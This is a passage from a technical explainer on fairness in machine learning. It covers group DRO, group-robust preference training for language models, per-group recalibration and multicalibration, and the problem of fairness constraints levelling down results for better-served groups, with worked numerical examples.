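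Some versions that use no group records create this balance indirectly. One gives more weight to held-out records on which the network did badly, which come disproportionately from small groups. Retraining the last layer appeals to developers in the EU mainly because it needs only a sample of group records, which makes the strict-necessity condition easier to meet.

### How far the gains extend

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, compared 20 methods on 12 datasets and trained more than 10,000 models. They distinguished several reasons why a model may fail a group:

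- Misleading clues: an attribute goes together with the outcome in the training data but not in use, as with men and dark hair.
- Rare outcomes: one outcome has far fewer records than the other.
- Rare attributes: some groups have few records, whatever their outcome.
- Missing attributes: some groups don't appear in the training data at all.

The methods consistently helped with misleading clues and rare outcomes, but they did little for rare attributes and made results worse for groups missing from the training data. Retraining the last stage on balanced data followed the same pattern, improving worst-group accuracy by 8.1% for misleading clues and 11.9% for rare outcomes, but not at all for rare attributes. Balancing the data while the earlier layers learned their features gave a 1.1% improvement for rare attributes.

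These results matter for demographic groups because the problem is often that a group is rare. However, the main comparison assumed that developers had no group records, so Group DRO used the outcome classes as its groups and could correct only an imbalance between outcomes. On one set of chest X-rays with rare outcomes, correcting that imbalance alone raised worst-group accuracy from 41.7% to 74.7%. On another set, where the main problem was rare attributes, worst-group accuracy fell slightly, from 68.6% to 67.4%. Group DRO did much better when Yang and colleagues gave it group records in training.

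They also found a simple way to choose a model without group records: pick the one with the highest accuracy on its worst outcome class. Across six datasets, this gave worst-group accuracy an average of 1.8 points below that of the ideal choice, compared with 15.0 points below when choosing by overall accuracy. Idrissi and colleagues' large losses from missing group records therefore arose partly because they chose models by overall accuracy instead.

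Raising worst-group accuracy can make positive labels less reliable. In several datasets, the models with the best worst-group accuracy had the lowest precision (the share of a class's predictions that are correct) in their worst class. In the two-group example, lowering the threshold to 0.3 also made group 2's positive labels less reliable. In medical screening, this could lead to many unnecessary follow-up tests.

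### When the training data misrepresent a group

Group DRO protects against a change in the mix of groups, but assumes that the records of each group are typical of its future members. That assumption is weakest for small groups, and it fails if a group changes over time. Konti, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty*, therefore add a step before the weights change. For every training record, the algorithm searches for a nearby altered record that maximizes

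loss − γ × distance from the original

where γ controls how costly it is to move away from the real record. It then calculates each group's loss from the altered records and updates the weights and the model as in group DRO.

They tested this on the Adult income data with six groups, formed by combining three racial categories with high or low income. The training data had equal numbers of people at each level of education, while the test data kept the original proportions. The figures are averages over ten runs.

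| Method | Average of the groups' accuracies | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | 55% | 8% |
| Group DRO | 70% | 56% |
| Group DRO with altered records | 71% | 61% |

Most of the improvement comes from group DRO. The new method's further gain of five points is uncertain, because results varied between runs by about four points for group DRO and six for the new method. Its advantage was larger when Konti and colleagues varied the share of highly educated people in the test data from 10% to 90%. Its worst-group accuracy stayed at 60% to 63%, compared with about 40% to 45% for group DRO. The comparison may favor the new method somewhat, because they reported its results at the best value they tried for γ, a setting that group DRO doesn't have.

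### Language models and people who disagree

The same objective applies when groups differ in what they want, not only in how well a model predicts them. Language model developers show people pairs of answers, ask which they prefer, and train the model to give answers like the preferred ones. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) when a separate reward model first learns to predict the preferences. Training on everyone's choices pooled together favors the majority's preferences.

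Suppose a model can answer a question in three ways, and two groups rate the answers from 0 to 1.

| Answer | Rating by the majority (90% of users) | Rating by the minority (10%) | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.90 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0.10 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.80 |

Maximizing the average rating selects answer A, which the minority rates at zero. Maximizing the lowest group rating selects C, which lowers the majority's rating by 0.2. If C didn't exist, giving A and B equally often would be best for the worst-off group. Both groups would then average 0.5, and the overall average would fall from 0.90 to 0.50. Maximizing the lowest group rating is therefore much more attractive when the model can find an acceptable compromise.

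MaxMin-RLHF, which Chakraborty and colleagues proposed in 2024, follows this approach without requiring group labels in advance. The algorithm alternates between assigning people to groups with similar preferences and fitting a reward model to each group. It then trains the language model to maximize the lowest expected reward across the groups, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

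Group Robust Preference Optimization, which Ramesh and colleagues introduced in the same year, uses recorded groups and no separate reward model. Its loss for one pair of answers is

−log σ(β (r₁ − r₀))

where σ is the logistic function, β is a constant, and r₁ and r₀ measure how much more likely the preferred and the rejected answer have become since training began, on a logarithmic scale. The algorithm averages this loss within each group and updates the group weights exponentially, as group DRO does. In tests on survey opinions from several countries, it improved results for the worst-served groups. (Its abbreviation, GRPO, is also that of Group Relative Policy Optimization, a common training method in which a "group" is a set of answers to one question.)

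Groups that are hard to predict can dominate training here too, because the members of some groups disagree with one another. If a group's members split evenly over every pair of answers, no model can bring the group's average loss below log 2, or about 0.69. If 90% of another group's members agree on every pair, that group's loss can fall to about 0.33. Training to minimize the largest group loss would then put most of its weight on the divided group, even though no model can predict that group's choices better than a coin flip.

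## Making scores mean the same thing in every group

A model's scores can be right on average but too low for one group and too high for another. Ordinary training often avoids this error if the model is accurate and either receives the sensitive attribute A or can infer it from other features. If the error remains, the developer can recalibrate the scores separately for each group, or use multicalibration to correct them across many overlapping groups. Both methods need extra records from every group, and neither guarantees useful scores, because a model that gives every member of a group the same score can be perfectly calibrated.

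### How a score can mislead

Suppose a model gives a score of 0.4 to 200 women and 200 men, and 100 of the women and 60 of the men turn out to be positive. That is 160 of 400 people, or 40%, so the score looks accurate if we ignore sex. But a score of 0.4 means a 50% chance for a woman and a 30% chance for a man.

The error affects any decision based on the score. If the score predicts a disease and a scan is worthwhile at a risk of 45% or more, none of these people get a scan, although the women should. If the threshold is 35%, they all get one, although the men shouldn't. A lender that sets interest rates by predicted defaults would charge the men for a third more defaults than they cause, and the women for a fifth fewer. A clinic that treats people in order of their scores would put a man with a score of 0.42 ahead of a woman with 0.4, although the woman's risk is probably higher. *Towards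 unraveling calibration biases in medical image analysis* (2023) points out that a single threshold implies the same error costs for every group only if the scores are equally well calibrated.

The group with the least accurate scores is not always a minority. *FairCal* (2021) examines software that judges whether two photographs show the same person. After the scores were recalibrated on all the pairs together, they were accurate overall but least accurate for white people. The software recognized white people better than average, and its scores understated its accuracy on them.

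Recalibrating everyone with the same formula can't solve the problem in the example, because women and men who both score 0.4 would still have equal scores afterwards.

### When ordinary training is enough

Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt (2018), in *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning*, prove that a model whose loss is close to the lowest possible is also close to calibrated in every group. Let f be the model's score and f* = P(Y = 1 | X, A) the best possible score, which uses both the features and the group. The calibration gap is the average distance between people's scores and the true share of positives among members of their group with the same score. In the example, it is 0.1. The theorem says

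calibration gap ≤ 4 √(excess loss / κ)

where the excess loss is the average loss of f minus that of f*, and κ is a constant that depends on the loss function. For squared loss, κ is 1, and a short argument gives a bound without the factor of 4:

calibration gap ≤ E|f − f*| ≤ √E[(f − f*)²] = √(excess loss)

The first inequality holds because the share of positives among group members with a given score is the average of their f* values, and the distance from the score to that average is never more than the average distance from the score to those values. The second holds because an average distance is never more than the square root of the average squared distance. If f* in the example is 0.5 for every woman and 0.3 for every man, the excess loss is 0.01, and its square root equals the gap of 0.1.

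The bound is weaker for small groups, because most of the excess loss may fall on them. For a group that makes up a share p of the population, the squared-loss bound becomes √(excess loss / p). An excess loss of 0.0001 limits the average gap to 1 percentage point, but the gap in a group that makes up 5% of the population could be as large as 4.5 points.

For squared loss, Liu and colleagues divide the excess loss into three parts:

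- loss from having too few training records to find the best parameters
- loss from using a type of model that is too simple
- loss from missing information, when A says something about the outcome that X does not.

The last part is the average variance of f* between people who have the same features but belong to different groups. In the example, this is the variance of 0.5 and 0.3, or 0.01, so it accounts for the whole gap. More records or a more flexible model would not reduce it. Including A as an input removes it completely, which is a strong argument for doing so. The sleep apnea example showed that a model without interactions can still use A badly, but that error belongs to the part caused by an overly simple model.

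Ordinary training is therefore enough when the model is flexible, the records are plentiful, and the features include the group or largely reveal it. It is also enough without A if A does not help predict the outcome once the features are known.

The Adult income data fit this description. Liu and colleagues trained a logistic regression on 80% of the 48,842 records and compared predicted with actual outcomes at ten levels of the score. With sex and race as inputs, the scores were calibrated for both attributes. Leaving out the group variable made calibration only slightly worse, and the groups' 95% confidence intervals still overlapped at every level. Overlapping intervals are weak evidence when a group is small, but the result agrees with the theory, since a person's sex can be inferred quite well from the other features in Adult. By contrast, the breast cancer model discussed earlier predicted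 far too few cancers among Black women when race was left out.

Liu and colleagues also found that differences in calibration between groups shrank when they added training records and grew when they removed features. Adding records did not reduce the gap in average scores between people from different groups who had the same outcome, because calibration and equal error rates conflict when base rates differ.

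Developers can't calculate the bound for their own models, because nobody knows the lowest possible loss on real data. They have to measure calibration in each group instead.

### Recalibrating each group

If a group's scores are consistently too high or too low, the simplest remedy is to learn a correction for that group:

1. Set aside records with known groups and outcomes that the model did not see in training.
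2. For each group, fit a function that turns the model's score into the share of positives at that score.
3. Apply each new person's group function to their score.
4. Measure calibration on a further set of records that neither the model nor the correction has used.

Step 1 matters because a flexible model's scores can look perfectly calibrated on its training records, which leaves no error to correct.

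Platt scaling and isotonic regression are two common ways of doing step 2. Platt scaling fits a logistic regression with the model's output as its only input:

new score = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a s + b)))

Here s is the model's output on the log-odds scale, and a and b are two numbers fitted to the group. With a = 1, setting b to 0.41 turns a woman's score of 0.4 into 0.5, and setting b to −0.44 turns a man's score of 0.4 into 0.3.

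Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher score never means a lower chance of being positive. It fits the non-decreasing step function with the smallest squared error. Suppose equal numbers of people have scores of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, and 20%, 45% and 35% of them, respectively, are positive. The last two shares are in the wrong order, so the method averages them to 40%, and the new scores are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4.

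Platt scaling needs fewer records than isotonic regression because it estimates only two numbers, but it can't correct an error that doesn't match the shape of its curve. Isotonic regression can fit any rising pattern, including one that is due to chance. Estimating a share near 40% to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes about 370 people. A developer who wants this precision in ten score ranges therefore needs a few thousand held-out members of each group.

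*On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) used different calibration methods depending on the amount of held-out data, although it fitted one correction for everyone rather than one per group. It used beta calibration, which estimates three numbers, for about 465 records and isotonic regression for about 80,000.

Correcting scores separately for each group hardly changes how people rank within their group, but it does change how they rank against people in other groups. This is necessary if women and men with equal scores have different risks. The correction also requires knowing every new person's group. A lender that isn't allowed to use race as an input generally can't use it to correct scores either.

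### Measuring calibration error in small groups

The usual measure is binned calibration error. The developer sorts people into bins by score, often 10 or 15 of equal width, and computes

Σₖ (nₖ / n) |average scoreₖ − share positiveₖ|

where nₖ is the number of people in bin k and n is the total. In the example, the error is 0.1 for women, 0.1 for men and zero for everyone together, because the two errors cancel within the bin.

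In small groups, this measure tends to be too high. The share of positives in a bin differs from the true probability by chance, and because the formula uses only the size of each difference, not its direction, these differences add up instead of cancelling. In a bin of m people with a true probability p, the average chance difference is about 0.8 √(p(1 − p)/m). For a perfectly calibrated model whose scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and sorted into ten bins, the measured error averages about 1 percentage point in a group of 10,000 people and about 10 points in a group of 100. A developer who compared the two groups could wrongly conclude that the model is less well calibrated for the smaller one.

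Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, showed the problem by simulating a perfectly calibrated model a million times, with 200 records and 15 bins each time. The measured calibration error was consistently large. This upward bias is worst when calibration is perfect, so successful recalibration makes group comparisons less reliable. The measure can also be too low when positive and negative errors cancel within a wide bin.

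Putting equal numbers of people in each bin reduces the bias, as does estimating the average difference due to chance in each bin and subtracting it. Roelofs and colleagues also propose using the largest number of bins for which the share of positives still rises from each bin to the next. In tests on ten image-recognition models, they found the best recalibration method for seven using this version, compared with three using the standard measure.

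*MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) avoids bins. It sorts people by score, finds the score interval where total outcomes and total scores differ most, and divides that difference by its standard error. The 200 women in the example have 100 positives where the scores predict 80, a difference of 2.9 standard errors. With 20 women and 10 positives, the gap would still be 10 percentage points, but only 0.9 standard errors. Even a calibrated model averages about 1.6 on this measure if its scores take many values, because the measure is based on the interval with the largest difference.

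Even a good measure gives uncertain results when groups have too few records. *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* reports a confidence interval for each group, based on 200 random resamples of its test records. In data on 4,652 young offenders in Catalonia, it compared 41 groups with at least 100 people each in the test data, but the uncertainty was so large that reliable statements about fairness were almost impossible. In a national depression registry, where every group had at least 2,000 test records, some groups were clearly better calibrated than others.

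### Multicalibration

Recalibrating by sex and then by age can fail because the groups overlap. A correction for people over 60 also changes the scores of women over 60, which may undo the correction for women. A separate correction for every combination of attributes avoids this, but as attributes are added, each combination soon has too few records.

Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, introduced multicalibration to handle overlapping groups. The developer chooses a collection of groups and a tolerance α, such as 5 percentage points. The algorithm then proceeds as follows:

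1. Start with the scores of a trained model, or give everyone a score of 0.5.
2. Divide the scores into narrow ranges, such as 0.4 to 0.5.
3. For each group and score range, compare the average score with the share of positives. Skip combinations with too few people.
4. If they differ by more than α, add the difference to the score of every group member in that range, keeping scores between 0 and 1.
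5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until no difference exceeds α.

At the end, the algorithm gives everyone in the same score range the range's average score.

The 400 people in the example can be divided by age as well as sex. The developer asks for calibration among women, men, people over 60 and younger people, but not among combinations such as women over 60.

| People with a score of 0.4 | Truly positive | Score after correcting women and men | Score after correcting both age groups |
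|---|---|---|---|
| 100 women over 60 | 60 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 100 younger women | 40 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 100 men over 60 | 40 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| 100 younger men | 20 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

The algorithm starts with women who score between 0.4 and 0.5. Their average score is 0.4, but 50% are positive, so it adds 0.1 to each woman's score. It then subtracts 0.1 from each man's score. When it checks people over 60, the only ones with a score of 0.5 are women, and 60% of them are positive, so it raises their score to 0.6. Three more corrections fix the other scores. Because the new scores had already separated women from men, all four combinations of sex and age end up calibrated, even though the developer never listed them. This is not guaranteed in general.

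The algorithm stops because every correction brings the scores closer to the true probabilities. Suppose m people have scores xᵢ and true probabilities pᵢ, and their scores are too low by δ on average. Adding δ to each score reduces the total squared distance from the truth by

Σ(pᵢ − xᵢ)² − Σ(pᵢ − xᵢ − δ)² = 2δ Σ(pᵢ − xᵢ) − mδ² = mδ²

since Σ(pᵢ − xᵢ) = mδ. In the example, correcting the 200 women reduces it by 200 × 0.01 = 2. The total starts at no more than 1 per person and can't fall below zero, so the number of corrections is limited. If the score ranges have width λ and every group contains at least a share γ of the population, the algorithm needs at most about 1/(α³λγ) corrections. With α = 0.05, λ = 0.1 and γ = 0.05, that is 1.6 million, far more than the six in the example.

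The same calculation shows that multicalibration does not have to reduce accuracy, unlike many repairs that equalize error rates. According to *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (2023), multicalibration requires a more complex model. *Who's the (Multi-)Fairest of Them All* (2024) explains that the developer has to store the corrections in order and apply them one by one to each new person's score.

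These results assume that the developer knows the true share of positives in every group and score range. With limited records, each correction can also fit chance patterns, and the danger grows because earlier corrections determine what the algorithm checks next. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues add random noise to the checks to prevent this. The number of records their guarantee requires grows roughly in proportion to

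log(number of groups) / (α^5.5 γ^1.5)

Adding groups therefore adds little to the number of records needed, but halving the tolerance multiplies that number by about 45, and halving the size of the smallest group nearly triples it.

Groups can also be defined by simple rules, such as having a low income and a long employment record. Checking every such group one by one would take too long, so the algorithm can train a second model to predict where the first one's scores are wrong. In the worst case, finding these errors is as difficult as some notoriously hard learning problems.

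### Competing with the best model for each group

Multi-group learning, a setting that Rothblum and Yona formalized, makes a related promise about loss. The developer has a set of candidate models H and a collection of groups G, which may overlap. The aim is a single predictor f that does nearly as well in every group g as the candidate that is best for that group:

L(f | g) ≤ minₕ L(h | g) + ε(g)

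Here L(f | g) is the average loss of f in group g, and ε(g) is a small allowance. The predictor usually can't be one of the candidates, because the best candidate for one group may be poor for another.

The method in *Simple and near-optimal algorithms for hidden stratification and multi-group learning* (Tosh and Hsu, 2021) starts with the candidate that is best overall. If another candidate does clearly better in one of the groups, the method adds a rule to the front of a list to use that candidate for members of that group. It repeats this step until no group would gain enough from a new rule. A new person gets a prediction from the first rule in the list that applies to them.

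The allowance in this method depends on the size of the smallest group, so one tiny group weakens the guarantee for all the others. A more complicated algorithm, which makes randomized predictions, achieves an allowance proportional to

√(log(|H| × |G|) / n_g)

where |H| and |G| are the numbers of candidates and groups, and n_g is the number of training records from group g. With 1,000 candidates and 50 groups, this is only about 25% larger than the corresponding term for choosing a candidate using that group's records alone.

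Multi-group learning avoids a weakness of minimax training, which can focus on the hardest group at the expense of the others. In the earlier example, minimax training gave everyone a score of 0.50. A multi-group predictor can give group 1 a score of 0.50 and group 2 its true rate of 0.10, because it aims for the best result achievable for each group. However, it requires each new person's group.

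### When multicalibration helps

Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024), in *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, ran multicalibration algorithms more than 40,000 times on five tabular datasets, each with 10 to 20 overlapping groups. Models that were well calibrated overall, such as neural networks, random forests and logistic regression, usually gained little. The table shows the worst group's calibration error, in percentage points, for predictions of medical visits among about 11,000 people. Haghtalab and colleagues published the later algorithm in 2023.

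| Model | No correction | Isotonic regression | Original multicalibration algorithm | Later algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 8.6 | 8.9 | 10.4 | 7.6 |
| Random forest | 8.3 | 8.4 | 10.4 | 10.1 |
| Logistic regression | 8.3 | 9.7 | 10.4 | 9.0 |
| Support vector machine | 18.6 | 21.8 | 10.4 | 15.5 |
| Decision tree | 16.6 | 18.6 | 10.4 | 15.5 |
| Naive Bayes | 28.7 | 12.2 | 10.4 | 15.5 |

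The original algorithm has the same error and the same accuracy, 83.5%, in every row. This is probably because its best setting used all the training data for the corrections, so the original model played no part. If so, the improvement for the last three models comes from replacing them. Some of the remaining error is probably noise, because the smallest groups Hansen and colleagues allowed had only 0.5% of the records, or about 55 people in this dataset.

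Isotonic regression fitted to everyone together was often nearly as good as multicalibration. That is possible only when the scores are wrong in a similar way in every group, so fitting everyone together fails in cases like the example with women and men.

Multicalibration was more useful on images and text. The original algorithm reduced the worst group's error in five of six experiments. The largest reduction, from 7 points to 2, was for a network that detects tumors in microscope images. On a set of online comments, the algorithm reduced the error from 6.0 points to 4.3, but isotonic regression reduced it to 3.2. Large networks are therefore not always multicalibrated. Some theorems imply that they should be if training minimizes the loss, but Hansen and colleagues note that those theorems assume an idealized training procedure.

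The need to hold out data was a major drawback. For a neural network on mortgage data, reserving 40% of the training data for corrections gave the lowest error for the worst group, but accuracy was about 2% lower than when 10% was reserved, which gave the highest accuracy. Reusing the training data avoids this tradeoff, but on a credit dataset it raised the worst group's error by 5 to 10 points for many models. The results also depended heavily on the algorithms' settings. Hansen and colleagues advise trying isotonic regression first and checking whether the worst group's error is acceptable.

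Meta's experience with its MCGrad algorithm is more favorable. Tax and colleagues designed MCGrad to need a list of features instead of a list of groups, partly because many engineers at Meta struggled to say which groups needed protection. The algorithm trains a sequence of small decision trees to correct the model's scores. The current score is one of the inputs, so the trees can find any combination of features and score range where the scores are wrong. MCGrad repeats this with the corrected scores until the loss on held-out data stops falling. If the first round doesn't help, it leaves the model unchanged.

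Across a very large number of automatically generated groups in 11 public datasets, MCGrad reduced a measure of the worst group's calibration error by an average of 56%, compared with 10% for isotonic regression and 1% for the original multicalibration algorithm. On the few groups that the researchers had specified in advance, the reductions were 54% for MCGrad, 16% for isotonic regression and 36% for the original algorithm.

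In live tests at Meta, MCGrad significantly outperformed Platt scaling on 24 of 27 models. In a separate evaluation of 120 models, it reduced the loss for 88.7% of them. But in a later evaluation of 65 models, a standard measure of how well a model finds positives fell by about 5% or more for the worst tenth. Tax and colleagues examined a sample of the poor results from these evaluations and traced most of them to engineers' mistakes, such as using training and test data from different populations.

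Tax and colleagues say their results contradict those of Hansen and colleagues, but the two studies measured different things. Hansen and colleagues measured the size of the error in a few groups, using datasets of up to 200,000 records. Tax and colleagues measured the statistical evidence of error in up to 3.2 million records, where even a tiny error is many standard errors from zero. On the public datasets, they also added flexible trees to a plain logistic regression, which would improve its predictions anyway. The tests on 27 models at Meta are better evidence that the method improves strong models, since those models were already made of trees. But the published results from Meta cover overall performance, so they don't show whether calibration improved for particular demographic groups.

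Data size partly explains why results vary. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) tested multicalibration on language models that grade other models' answers, with groups defined by features of the answers. MCGrad had lower errors than two methods that ignore groups in all 14 comparisons. Two other multicalibration methods sometimes failed to, mostly on the two smallest datasets. *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (2026) identifies another difficulty, that most correction algorithms must round the scores to a fixed set of values at every step.

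### What calibrated scores can still hide

Scores can be calibrated for a group without distinguishing between its members. In the two-group example from the first section, 24% of group 2's 1,000 members are truly positive, and the model can identify 100 who each have a 90% chance of being positive. If it instead gave all 1,000 members a score of 0.24, the scores would still be perfectly calibrated. But with a threshold of 0.5, nobody in group 2 would get a loan, including the 90 people among those 100 who would have repaid. This can happen unintentionally if training reduces the loss more by improving predictions for other groups.

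Hébert-Johnson and colleagues give the example of Tay-Sachs disease, which is much more common among Ashkenazi Jews than in the general population. A genetics company could give all its Ashkenazi customers the same elevated risk score and still be calibrated. Multicalibration prevents this if the collection of groups includes one that separates people at high risk from the rest, but it can't help if the company never collected the information needed to tell them apart. You can detect the problem from a group's AUC, which is 0.5 when everyone within the group has the same score.

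Recalibration can also add errors when the recorded outcomes are wrong. If the records miss some of a group's positives, recalibration lowers that group's scores, and calibration tests on the same records won't reveal the mistake.

Finally, calibrated scores can distribute scarce places unevenly. In the two-group example, a third of the truly positive people are in group 2. If a program has 500 places and fills them in order of score, it takes everyone with a score of 0.9, and only 20% of those people belong to group 2. *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* found the same pattern in the depression registry. People in groups with a higher AUC tended to get more extreme scores, so a program that started with the highest scores would reach them sooner.

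## Checking that no group was made worse off

A fairness method can close the gap between two groups by making the model worse for one or both of them. This is called levelling down. Researchers have found signs of it in popular fairness software, and several methods made image classifiers less accurate for every group. Developers can detect it by comparing each group's results with the same group's results under an ordinary pooled model, instead of looking only at the gap. They can prevent it by setting a minimum standard for every group, or by giving a group its own model where that model does better. However, separate models often do worse than a pooled one when groups are small.

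### How a fairness constraint permits levelling down

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, object to levelling down, which means making the better-served group worse off without helping the worse-served one. The earlier repair with 480 errors did this by lowering group 1's true positive rate and leaving group 2 as it was. If lowering group 1's rate had been necessary to help group 2, the repair would have been a trade-off instead.

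Requiring equality doesn't prevent such losses, because it doesn't specify what the equal value should be. A model satisfies demographic parity if it labels 80% of each group positive, or 10%, or none. Developers usually pick the most accurate model that meets the requirement, and this tends to make the better-served group worse off. Changing a decision reduces accuracy least when the model is unsure about it, and both groups have such cases. Moving positive labels from uncertain cases in the better-served group to uncertain cases in the worse-served group therefore reduces accuracy less than raising the worse-served group to the other's level, which would mean overruling confident predictions.

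Mittelstadt and colleagues imagine a system that predicts lung cancer and misses more future cases among Black patients than among white patients. The developer first labels more Black patients high-risk, accepting more false alarms to miss fewer cancers. Eventually, labelling any more of them high-risk would cause too many false alarms. If a gap remains, a method that requires equal miss rates starts changing white patients' labels from high-risk to low-risk. Doctors then miss more cancers in white patients, and no Black patient is better off.

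A penalty on the gap can have the same effect. Dwork, Immorlica and colleagues (2017), in *Decoupled classifiers for fair and efficient machine learning*, calculate how strong the penalty has to be. If L₁ and L₂ are the groups' error rates, one natural objective is

(1 − λ)(L₁ + L₂) + λ |L₁ − L₂|

The difference |L₁ − L₂| equals 2 max(L₁, L₂) − (L₁ + L₂), so the objective can also take the form

2λ max(L₁, L₂) + (1 − 2λ)(L₁ + L₂)

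At λ = 0.5, only the worst group's error rate matters. Above 0.5, the total has a negative weight, so the objective rewards extra errors in the better-served group. Suppose one model has error rates of 10% and 20%, and another has 20% in both groups. At λ = 0.4, the objective is 0.22 for the first model and 0.24 for the second, so training selects the first. At λ = 0.6, the values are 0.18 and 0.16, so training selects the second, although it helps neither group. Dwork and colleagues compare this to a teacher who can't bring one group of students up to another's level within a semester, and so deliberately misteaches the stronger group.

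### Evidence from software and images

Mittelstadt and colleagues ran the introductory example from Fairlearn, a widely used fairness toolkit. The example applies Agarwal and colleagues' reductions method to a decision tree that predicts income in the Adult data. They let the tree grow deeper so that it could treat the groups differently, then equalized selection rates, true positive rates and true negative rates, one at a time. Each time, the rate rose for the worse-served group and fell for the better-served one. The same happened when they used IBM's toolkit, AI Fairness 360, to reweight German credit records.

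Mittelstadt and colleagues acknowledge that these runs don't prove levelling down, because the losses may have been necessary for the gains. They add that researchers usually report only the difference between the groups' rates, which hides even the losses.

The evidence from computer vision is stronger. Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022), in *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, tested fairness methods on the CelebA face photographs. Their networks recognized 13 features, such as glasses and smiles. The two groups were people labeled male in the dataset and everyone else. In the table, which averages over the 13 features, "better" and "worse" refer to the groups with the higher and lower values on each measure. FairMixup has its own baseline because it used a different network and larger images.

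| Training | Accuracy: better group | Accuracy: worse group | True positive rate: better group | True positive rate: worse group | Gap in true positive rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 94.5% | 90.1% | 73.9% | 61.3% | 12.5 |
| Penalty on the gap | 94.4% | 87.9% | 56.1% | 52.3% | 3.8 |
| Artificial photos to balance the data | 94.0% | 89.9% | 70.4% | 61.3% | 9.1 |
| Artificial photos of the worst group | 94.4% | 90.4% | 74.1% | 59.8% | 14.3 |
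| Pooled (FairMixup's baseline) | 93.9% | 91.4% | 80.9% | 72.9% | 8.0 |
| FairMixup | 90.4% | 86.4% | 47.9% | 44.3% | 3.6 |

The penalty removed more than two thirds of the gap, but it lowered the true positive rate by 18 points in one group and 9 points in the other. FairMixup, which trains on blends of images from the two groups, lowered the rate in the worse-served group by 29 points. These two methods would rank above the others if judged only by the last column.

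This happens because the network fits the training data almost perfectly, which is also why group DRO failed on these photographs. A constraint that is already met on the training data can't move errors from one group to another, but it can disrupt training and make the network worse in general. The gap between groups often shrinks when a network gets worse, and it disappears if the network guesses at random.

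The paper's conclusion that fairness methods harm every group holds better for accuracy than for true positive rates. One method, domain-independent training, raised the worse-served group's true positive rate from 57.1% to 66.1% but lowered each group's accuracy by about 0.6 points. Zietlow and colleagues' own method, which adds artificial photographs of whichever group is doing worst, raised the worse-served group's accuracy by 0.2 points but lowered its true positive rate by 1.6 points. This method helped more when the groups were defined by both sex and the feature to be recognized. The worst-served of these four groups then gained 6.3 points of accuracy, while overall accuracy fell by 1.6 points.

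Medical images show a similar pattern. In *Achieving Fairness Without Harm via Selective Demographic Experts*, Tan, Wang and colleagues compared six existing fairness methods with pooled training on skin lesions, chest X-rays and eye scans, each with two sensitive attributes. In 18 of the 36 comparisons, the worst-served group had a lower AUC than under pooled training. Many of the differences are below one point, and each figure averages only three runs, so chance probably explains some of them. The clearest case involves a method that removes information about sex from the network's internal features. On skin lesions, it cut the AUC gap between men and women from 2.8 points to 0.75 by lowering one group's AUC by 3 points and the other's by 1.

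### When a loss can be justified

Some philosophers, called strict egalitarians, hold that equality is good in itself. On this view, levelling down, which means removing an inequality by making the better-off worse off, improves matters in one respect even if nobody gains. Critics object with cases like abolishing public housing because only some people have it. Most egalitarians also value welfare, so they can accept that levelling down improves equality and still reject it overall. For a cancer test, the case for levelling down is very weak, because a missed tumor harms one patient without helping any other.

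Equality can also have benefits, such as reducing stigma or resentment. Dwork and colleagues accept that an institution may prefer a lottery to any inequity between groups. This argument for equality is most plausible where public trust in equal treatment matters more than getting each decision right. But a developer who relies on it should be able to show that the benefit exists, and Mittelstadt and colleagues find that fairness research rarely measures such benefits.

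Scarcity is a more practical reason to accept a loss. If a program has a fixed number of places, one group can gain places only if another loses them. In the two-group example, if there are 500 places, they go to everyone with a score of 0.9. Moving 100 of them from people in group 1 to people in group 2 with a score of 0.4 lowers group 1's true positive rate from 75% to about 56% and raises group 2's from 37.5% to about 54%. The program also reaches 400 truly positive people instead of 450. That reduction may or may not be justified, but the change isn't levelling down, because group 2 received every place that group 1 lost.

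Correct predictions aren't scarce in this way, since diagnosing one patient correctly doesn't prevent a correct diagnosis for another. But the treatment or scan that follows may be scarce, so the developer has to find out whether capacity is fixed before using scarcity to justify making a group worse off.

### Comparing each group with the pooled model

Mittelstadt and colleagues consider the gap useful as a warning that something may be wrong, but not as the basis for choosing a model. Zietlow and colleagues recommend judging a model by the error of its worst-served group. A fuller check looks at every group:

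1. Train a pooled model of the same kind on the same data, with equally thorough tuning. Set its threshold according to how harmful each kind of error is.
2. Before seeing any results, choose the measures that reflect harm in this task. Include both true and false positive rates, because a model can reach a true positive rate of 100% by labelling everyone positive.
3. On data that neither model has seen, calculate every group's rates under both models and list them side by side.
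4. Test whether each change is larger than chance would produce, as in the fair-use test for adding an attribute.
5. If every group does at least as well as before, keep the new model. If every group does worse, discard it.
6. If one group gained and another lost, give the losing group its old threshold or model back. If the other group keeps its gain, the loss was unnecessary.

The most accurate equal-opportunity repair of the two-group example fails this check because it lowered group 1's true positive rate from 75% to 70.8% to match group 2's. Restoring group 1's old threshold cuts total errors from 378 to 360 without making group 2 worse off, but it leaves a gap of about four percentage points between the groups' true positive rates.

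Step 6 works only if each group has its own threshold or model. With a single shared model, the developer can instead search for another shared model that keeps the worse-served group's gain but harms the other groups less. The step also doesn't apply when the number of places is fixed, because restoring the old threshold would select more people than there are places.

### Minimum standards instead of equal ones

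Mittelstadt and colleagues propose replacing equality with minimum-rate constraints, which require every group to reach a chosen rate. The developer picks the most accurate model that meets them. Suppose the minimum true positive rate in the two-group example is 70%. Group 1 already exceeds it, so decisions about its members don't change. Group 2 reaches it when 195 of its 200 people at 0.4 receive positive labels. The model then makes 359 errors, fewer than with equal opportunity, and nobody loses a positive label.

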